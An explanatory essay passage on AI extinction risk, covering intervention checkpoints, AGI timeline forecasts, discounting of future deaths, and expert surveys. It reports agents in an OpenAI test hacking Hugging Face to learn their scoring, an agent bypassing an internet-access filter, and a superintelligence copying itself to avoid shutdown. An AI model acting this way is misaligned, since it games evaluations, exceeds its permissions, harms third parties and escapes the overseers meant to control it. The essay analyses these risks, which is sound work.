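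Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company. They broke into Hugging Face to get information about how a test was scored, which would help them do well in it. This is a small-scale example of the kind of subgoal that Hinton and Bostrom warned about. The agents also cooperated in a way that OpenAI had not anticipated, which supports what the reader told Patel, that AI systems can act as a group.

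The incident is still very far from mass death. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so their hacking is less surprising than it would be from a system built for other work. Breaking into computers is also well short of the control over physical systems that Vermeer's team at RAND thought extinction would require. The agents were interested in how their test was marked, and there is no sign that they wanted to hurt people, let alone kill everyone.

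How much should the break-in change anyone's mind? Let A be the claim that capable AI systems will sometimes break out of their limits in ways nobody intended. Then, for disasters that depend on A,

P(disaster) = P(A) × P(the remaining steps, given A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought A was 50 per cent likely and the remaining steps were 1 per cent likely given A. They would put the chance of disaster at 0.5 per cent. If the break-in convinced them that A was certain, their estimate would rise to 1 per cent. To raise it further, they would need a reason to think the later steps were more likely too. OpenAI's failure to notice the attack is a modest reason to think so, because those steps include people failing to catch the problem in time.

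The objection that these scenarios come from science fiction is also weaker than it looks. Mounk mentioned to Kaplan that developers train AI systems on text that includes stories about machines taking over the world, and that some people think the systems may learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave. This is speculation, but if it were correct, the idea's origin in fiction would be a reason for concern.

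A critic can accept all this and still reject the extinction scenarios. Pinker takes seriously the dangers of inadequately restrained AI agents, bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. The break-in supports an early step in the takeover scenario, which refutes the blanket claim that nothing observed supports the fears, but the later steps remain about as uncertain as before.

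### Could people simply stop it?

The most obvious remedy is not to build the dangerous machine at all. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker imagined a doomsday computer that was malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, and advised, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues develop this thought into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention argument. It has three premises. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after events had passed several checkpoints. At each checkpoint people would have an opportunity to intervene. And the checkpoints include at least these five:

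- whether to build a superintelligence;
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs;
- whether to develop a fully automated economy;
- whether to let it have weapons of mass destruction;
- whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat.

Some critics conclude that people can prevent the disaster by making good decisions. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in a Noema essay on the illusion of AI's existential risk that a superintelligence would want to preserve us because it would need people to supply its energy and chips, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which is still far off. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, argued in 2016 that people would switch off a dangerous AI, asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk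 from AI himself, though he was worried about misuse rather than superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after, and have little confidence in the later ones. A superintelligence, which by definition greatly exceeds human ability, could earn money on the financial markets, gain access to weapons by hacking, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

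But much of this follows from the definition. If a superintelligence is a system that can get around any obstacle, then no obstacle will stop it. Real systems will probably pass through many levels of ability first, and at most of them they will be able to defeat only some safeguards. People who switched off a system at one of those levels would learn something about how to control the next. That makes the division between before and after less sharp than Swoboda and colleagues suggest, and gives people more chances to intervene, provided progress is gradual and they notice the warnings.

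Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but say this hope depends on people recognising that they are about to build something dangerous, and on everyone able to build it holding back. Neither can safely be assumed. AI models have developed new abilities that their developers didn't expect, and tools for examining the inside of a model can give plausible but misleading explanations. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined it. They concluded that companies which would not stop when there was relatively little money in the technology were unlikely to act responsibly when the stakes were highest.

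Events in 2026 make that look too pessimistic. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company interrupted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past a filter that limited its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also decided not to release its latest model because, in tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

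So AI companies can stop, even when stopping costs them money. But in both cases the agents had got past their limits before OpenAI acted, and the victim raised the alarm after the July attack. People did notice, as Schmidt expected, but they were not the people responsible for the system. A developer that withholds a model from release can also still run it. The July attack came from a test, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have prevented it.

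These were also mostly decisions by one company about its own systems. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists among the week's news that Google had restricted access to a new model over safety concerns, and that China had rejected Amodei's call to slow AI development. The advice "don't build one" works only if every developer follows it. If ten developers decided independently, and each had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. An agreement that linked their decisions could raise that figure a great deal, and one developer's fear of being overtaken could lower it.

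Some critics also argue that the real problem is human failings, such as greed and carelessness, and that correcting those would deal with AI as well. OpenAI, for example, built an enclosure that leaked and then failed to watch it. But Swoboda and colleagues answer that almost any technological accident can be traced back to a human failing, so blaming human failings does not help anyone decide what to correct. To find out which failings matter most, people would have to study the disaster scenarios that these critics want them to ignore. Swoboda and colleagues add that there may be only one chance to get superintelligence right.

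The Checkpoints argument shows that disaster is not inevitable, but it gives much weaker support for calling the danger remote, because a checkpoint protects people only if they are worried enough to use it. Pinker recommends independent oversight and human control, which are ways of making sure that somebody uses the checkpoints.

### Who profits from the story?

Ball objects that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He therefore thinks the proper reply to the warnings is to question the framing rather than the probabilities. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" because journalists had assumed that the people who make AI must know best whether it will kill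 us.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of the charge that AI companies talk about extinction for their own benefit. They might do it to advertise their products, to draw attention away from the harm they do now, or to persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with the technology. He thinks all three are clearly false, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb" if real.

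Alexander's first piece of evidence is that independent experts are just as concerned as those in the companies. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Because he gives no matching figures for company staff, the survey shows only that many independent experts are concerned.

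Some people have also risked losing money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although doing so could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says that he is not worried. If a financial interest discredits a speaker, it discredits some of the people offering reassurance as well as some of those raising the alarm. Swoboda and colleagues similarly note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

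Amodei began warning about AI before he co-founded Anthropic. Alexander found a record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he publicly worried that competition would lead companies to neglect safety.

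The old records of sincere concern are strong evidence against a deliberate plot, but Ball's charge doesn't require one. He writes that the technology companies "now seem to believe this myth themselves". People can sincerely believe a story that is also convenient for them, and the convenience may help explain why investors and journalists repeat it. The claim that the industry invented the story is easier to test, and it is wrong, because Turing, Wiener and Good described the danger between 1951 and 1965, when there were no AI companies to profit from it. The industry may still have amplified the story and shaped how people tell it.

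A speaker's motive matters when people have to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose a man who sells boilers says that yours is leaking carbon monoxide. If you have only his word for it, the profit he would make on a new one is a good reason to ask somebody else, but it isn't evidence that your boiler is safe. If he hands you a working detector and you read it yourself, his motive no longer matters.

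Hubinger gave his probability without a calculation anyone could check, so people who accept it are trusting his honesty and judgement. Even if he is completely honest, he may lack the relevant expertise. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* shares Marcus's doubt that the insiders who predict extinction know much outside their own field. People don't learn how epidemics spread or how wars end by training a language model. Bender's complaint about expertise is therefore a good reason to give such figures less weight, whatever the motives behind them. The article also warns critics of AI against dismissing every warning as an attempt to scare people, because that explanation too conveniently confirms what they already think.

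Instrumental convergence is an argument whose steps anyone can examine, so its strength doesn't depend on whether the people who repeat it own shares in an AI company. Many real cases mix argument with testimony, because a sound argument may start from facts that only a company knows. The Hugging Face attack could have been one of these, but Hugging Face disclosed it first and METR investigated it separately. Nobody therefore has to take OpenAI's word that the attack happened, even if they suspect OpenAI of boasting about how clever its agents were.

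## How far off is the danger, and should distance in time count?

In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng argued that the danger was too distant to deserve attention now. Ng, a computer scientist who had worked on AI at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. He said he did not try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". If people ever colonise Mars, overcrowding there might kill many of them, but nobody can usefully work on that today.

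Ng claimed both that the danger was far off and that early work on it would achieve nothing. His evidence for the distance was that translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people did. He inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Machine translation has since improved so much that the example no longer supports his claim. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter he wrote the week after the Statement on AI Risk appeared in 2023, he still could not see how AI would cause extinction. But he did not argue that the danger was far off, and he said he felt a responsibility to keep an open mind.

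### When should people start preparing?

Stuart Russell, who directs a centre at Berkeley that studies how to keep AI under human control, answered the Mars comparison in 2019. The right time to worry, wrote Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. In its simplest form the rule is:

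latest safe starting date = date of the danger − time needed to prepare

If a danger is due in 2060, preparations that take 25 years can start as late as 2035, but preparations that take 40 years should have started in 2020.

With AI, both the arrival date and the time needed to prepare are uncertain, which makes waiting riskier than the formula suggests. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that dangerous AI will arrive within 30 years, and that preparing for it takes ten. If preparation starts in 20 years, there is an even chance that the danger will arrive before the work is finished. People who want better odds have to plan for earlier dates too.

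Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is false, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggests comparing AI to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. According to TIME's article *Stuart Russell*, his book *Human Compatible* imagines aliens emailing humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sending back an out-of-office reply.

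Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts and found that most thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* argued in response that this was no reason to ignore a catastrophe. Many ordinary projects run for longer than 25 years, and governments that plant oak forests or dig stores for nuclear waste are planning for future generations.

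None of this answers Ng's claim that early work would achieve nothing. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and estimate its size, so engineers would know what they had to deflect, but in 2015 nobody knew what a human-level AI would look like. Someone trying to make AI safe in 1960 would probably have studied programs made of handwritten rules, and much of that work would be useless for systems that learn from data. When a problem is that vague, it can make sense to spend a little money on general questions and save most of it for later.

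This part of Ng's case is weaker now than in 2015, because researchers can study agents that plan, use tools and sometimes break out of their test environments. These may be the wrong kind of system to study, but they exist, unlike the overpopulation on Mars to which Ng compared the danger.

### When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

People who forecast AI progress usually give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly what people can across most kinds of intellectual work. Their dates differ partly because they define AGI differently.

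*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses one of the most demanding definitions of AGI. A system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. It asked when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system existed.

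The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent and chose a median date of 2047. Newspapers tend to shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", but the date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century. Combining the two figures gives a probability by 2050 of roughly

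0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. The same sum for 2039 gives 20 per cent. (These are approximations, since the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.) So a panel with a reputation for caution implies about a one in five chance of a very demanding form of AGI within 13 years.

The institute had not asked its panel this question before, so nobody can say whether the panel's date has moved. But the panel raised its estimate of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

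The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress, though it has moved its forecast both later and earlier. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines an automated coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

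The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a calculation simple enough to do by hand. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which would end in spring 2028 if counted from August 2026.

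The guesses are hard to check. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the automated coder by almost two years, to 2030. A doubling time twice as long would delay it by about as much. The result is therefore less sensitive to the disputed starting point than one might expect, provided the growth is exponential and remains so.

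On 5 November METR published a report that changed the group's forecasts again. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work on AI. The investigation lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, although people still directed the research.

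Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's own median had been about 2030. The group gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and the dates would be later if governments or companies did.

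METR's report is good evidence that AI research at Anthropic has sped up, but outsiders can't fully check the explanation. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but higher spending can also pay for things other than training.

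Naam's main objection is to the benchmarks behind short forecasts. METR's best-known benchmark measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human. Estimates from such benchmarks put the leading models' time horizons at several hours for 80 per cent success. Naam looked instead at figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' use of AI. He found an 80 per cent time horizon of only about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests. The benchmark estimates were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

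A 33-fold gap would delay the danger less than it seems to, because it is only about five doublings. Kokotajlo thinks the METR horizon doubles every four months, and at that rate AI at OpenAI would reach the benchmark's present level in 20 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If it doubles only once a year, reaching that level will take five years, and the benchmark horizon will have risen further by then. The length of the delay therefore depends on whether work inside AI companies is speeding up as fast as test scores are, and METR and Naam based their answers on different companies.

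Some people who take the danger seriously think the November forecasts went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and has called for a pause.

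Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also moved his estimate for AGI earlier. He said in December 2025 that it was five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it might arrive around 2030. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) later reported his estimate as 2028 or 2029. He acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention, which is a reason to treat his dates with some care. He also thinks researchers still have to solve several problems, including models' inability to keep learning after training.

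Forecasters' past errors give some guidance on whom to believe. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

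The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be repeating this mistake. In the spring, its experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the length of task AI would manage at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But underestimating test scores doesn't necessarily mean the experts expect AGI too late. If Naam is right, scores can rise quickly without AI becoming able to do every professional's job much sooner.

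These forecasts for AGI run from 2027 to the middle of the century, and nobody should be confident about when in that range it will arrive. A group that moves its date by several years twice within 12 months is reporting honestly, but on very weak evidence. Still, none of the medians is close to the hundreds of years that Ng suggested. Mass death might come years after AGI, or earlier through the misuse of a weaker system, or never.

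### Does a later death count for less?

Suppose the danger really is a century away. Some people would say that it then matters less, however well we could prepare for it. Economists express such judgements with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they count a future benefit or harm for less than a present one. The standard formula takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who studied in 1928 how much a nation ought to save:

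r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of income per person. δ (delta) is pure time preference, the part of the rate that counts welfare for less only because it comes later. η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as a person gets richer. A pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. With δ at 1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, the discount rate is 3 per cent.

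The growth term, ηg, has a strong justification. If our great-grandchildren will be five times as rich as we are, taking £100 from a poor family now to give those descendants £110 would be a bad bargain. This is a reason to discount money, but being killed is no less bad for a person because everyone else has become richer. If people become poorer, as they might after a disaster, the term becomes negative, and money is worth more in the future than it is now.

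Governments blur this distinction when they express deaths in money. For each death averted they count a sum called the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Richer people pay more for safety, so this value rises as incomes grow. If it rises in proportion to income, and η is 1, its growth cancels the growth term in r and leaves only δ. An analyst who discounts future deaths at the full rate r but keeps the value of each life at today's level therefore values the lives of richer future people at less than their own spending on safety would imply.

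Interest is also a reason to delay spending on safety research, but only if the research would still be done in time. At 3 per cent, £1 million invested today becomes £1.8 million in 20 years, which could then pay for more research. But the larger fund cannot make up for the lost years if the work has a long lead time.

For deaths, then, most of the argument is about δ. Ramsey left it out of his main calculation. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, had argued that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. A child who dies in 2126 will suffer and lose as much as a child who dies today.

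In a 1992 essay, the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against pure time preference, which counts a harm for less just because it happens later. They asked readers to imagine learning, on turning 21, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a rate of only 1 per cent a year, one death in her time would outweigh more than 400 million deaths 2,000 years later, which few people would accept.

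Some defenders of pure time preference appeal to partiality. Most of us think it is right to care more about our own children than about strangers, and people in the distant future are strangers. Cowen and Parfit allow that such ties matter, but point out that they don't weaken by a fixed percentage each year. Someone born in 300 years is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 200. Partiality is also a weaker excuse for harming people than for failing to help them. I may spend my money on my daughter instead of a stranger, but I may not poison the stranger's well for her convenience. So the argument is of limited use to anyone building a dangerous machine.

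Giving less weight to the future can also be defended on democratic grounds, since voters do prefer benefits sooner and governments are supposed to do what voters want. This may entitle an elected government to do so, but it does not show that the voters are right, and the people who would bear the consequences have no vote.

The best argument for pure time preference is that without it, we should apparently live in poverty for the sake of later generations. If investments pay a return and every generation counts equally, each pound we save can help a great many future people. The economist Partha Dasgupta calculated that in a simple economy where investments earn 4 per cent, a δ of 0.1 per cent and an η of 1 would require people to save 97.5 per cent of their income. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such results justified some pure time preference, because people cannot be morally required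 to sacrifice so much.

But there are other ways to avoid that conclusion. In Dasgupta's model, raising η from 1 to 2 halves the required saving to about 49 per cent, because it gives more weight to later generations being richer. Parfit answered that if there is a limit to the sacrifices people are morally required to make, we should say so directly rather than pretend that later deaths are less bad. The saving argument also has little bearing on a danger that people could reduce at modest cost.

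These questions became politically important in a dispute about climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3 per cent, that gave a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and supported large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, used a δ of 1.5 per cent, an η of 2 and growth of about 2 per cent, which gave 5.5 per cent and supported a more gradual start. Damage of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £249,000 today at Stern's rate and about £4,700 at Nordhaus's.

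Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments. Otherwise, governments would fund projects that leave future people worse off than ordinary investments would. Stern replied that markets show how living people trade off their own income over time, but little about what they owe to people not yet born. Both points are reasonable, since they address different questions.

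Only about a third of the gap between their rates comes from δ, and the rest comes from the growth term, which applies to money. Stern included his 0.1 per cent to account for the chance that some disaster ends humanity in a given year, leaving nobody to benefit, and not because he thought later people mattered less.

The table shows how many later deaths would weigh as much as one death now under Stern's δ, Nordhaus's δ, and the 3 per cent that Nordhaus used in earlier work.

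| Yearly discount on deaths | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 per cent | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 per cent | 1.3 | 1.8 | 19 |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a disaster that killed 800 million people a century from now would weigh as much as about 42 million deaths today, which is still more than twice the number of soldiers and civilians killed in the First World War by most counts. If it happened 20 years from now, it would weigh as much as 443 million deaths, and ten years from now, 595 million. The choice of rate therefore matters a great deal if the danger is a century away, but fairly little if the shorter forecasts are right. Discounting over 20 years reduces the weight by a factor of 1.8, which is small compared with the disagreement over how likely the disaster is.

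The main arguments for discounting are also weaker when the danger is near, because most of the victims would be people alive now rather than a distant generation with no vote and no ties to us. About 130 million babies are born each year, so roughly three-quarters of the people alive in 2046 have already been born. People can care about a disaster in 2040, when a child born this year would be at secondary school, without deciding whether losing all the generations that might follow would be even worse.

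## How likely is it, and can the estimates be trusted?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) places LeCun at the bottom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99 per cent, near the top. After Coxon resigned, more people in the industry gave estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 per cent with no time limit. It also lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology.

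These figures are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Irving also gave his in a series of interviews filmed by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number of them work on safety, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Finding out what the rest of the field thinks requires asking researchers who did not come forward.

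### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the third survey, in October 2023, it wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

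The group carried out its fourth survey, the one Alexander cited, in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the same question was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The mean had risen by only about two points in a year, so the doubling of the median from 5 per cent does not show that concern had doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their minds. The share of respondents who gave an answer of at least 10 per cent was between 41 and 51 per cent in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51 per cent in the fourth survey.

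The question in both surveys, like p(doom), covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so neither survey gives a probability of extinction alone. The question also had no deadline. In 2023, AI Impacts asked another group the same question about the next 100 years only, and their median was again 5 per cent, with a mean of 14.4 per cent.

A third group answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their answers should have been lower than those to the general question, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, but they were higher, with a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4 per cent. AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large in samples of this size. The respondents' estimates are therefore inconsistent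 as probabilities.

Wording can affect non-specialists far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. The researchers think wording would affect AI specialists less, because they are used to numbers and because those who had thought most about the risk tended to give higher figures.

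AI Impacts had a response rate of 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in its fourth survey, and worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* adds that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. Grace and colleagues kept the description of the survey in their invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and they checked for a large bias and found no sign of one. If everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation would have answered zero, the mean for all those invited would have been about 2.4 per cent, which is the lowest it could have been.

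Self-selection can produce very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was between 40 and 60 per cent.

Knowing how to build AI also does not make someone an expert on how it might go wrong. Only 21 per cent of the specialists surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least familiar with such ideas tended to be the least concerned. Perhaps learning the arguments would make them worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about the arguments, so the correlation does not show which came first.

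Researchers who give a high estimate of extinction risk may still worry more about other things. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud, because fraud is already happening.

Many similar answers can also give a false impression of independent agreement. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The result matched the median of the fourth survey, but the researchers warn that the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Human specialists read those polls too, so their answers may not be independent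 either.

### The forecasting tournament

AI specialists may know the technology, but few have shown any skill at prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought them together with superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts in various fields, spent four months forecasting dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved others' forecasts.

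The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which is mass death in the sense used here. These were the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent |
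| AI causes mass death | 2.13 per cent | 12 per cent |

The specialists thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Dividing the first row by the second shows roughly how likely each group thought it was that a disaster on this scale would kill everyone. The result is 18 per cent for the superforecasters and 25 per cent for the specialists, though it is only approximate because the figures are medians. The two groups therefore disagreed much less about Marcus's question, how a disaster could kill the whole species, than about whether AI would cause mass death at all.

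The organisers had hoped that the groups would converge after hearing each other's arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that on most of the risks they did not. One difficulty was that nobody can pay a prize in 2022 for a correct forecast about 2100, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction. So for the distant questions, the tournament rewarded people partly for predicting what other forecasters would say, which gave them a weaker reason to get the answer right.

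The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group were specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The question this time was whether AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how they spent weeks reading and debating, then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, and neither group had moved far.

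One of the project's most useful tests was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected even this test to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. In an article on the project, the journalist Dylan Matthews concludes that a lack of information cannot explain the disagreement, since weeks of new information had changed so little. Rosenberg (2025) later published the project in a scientific journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

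The two groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This question covers more outcomes than the one about 2100, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Still, many of the sceptics thought AI could be harmful but expected change to come slowly, so their view of the danger was closer to "far in time" than to "improbable".

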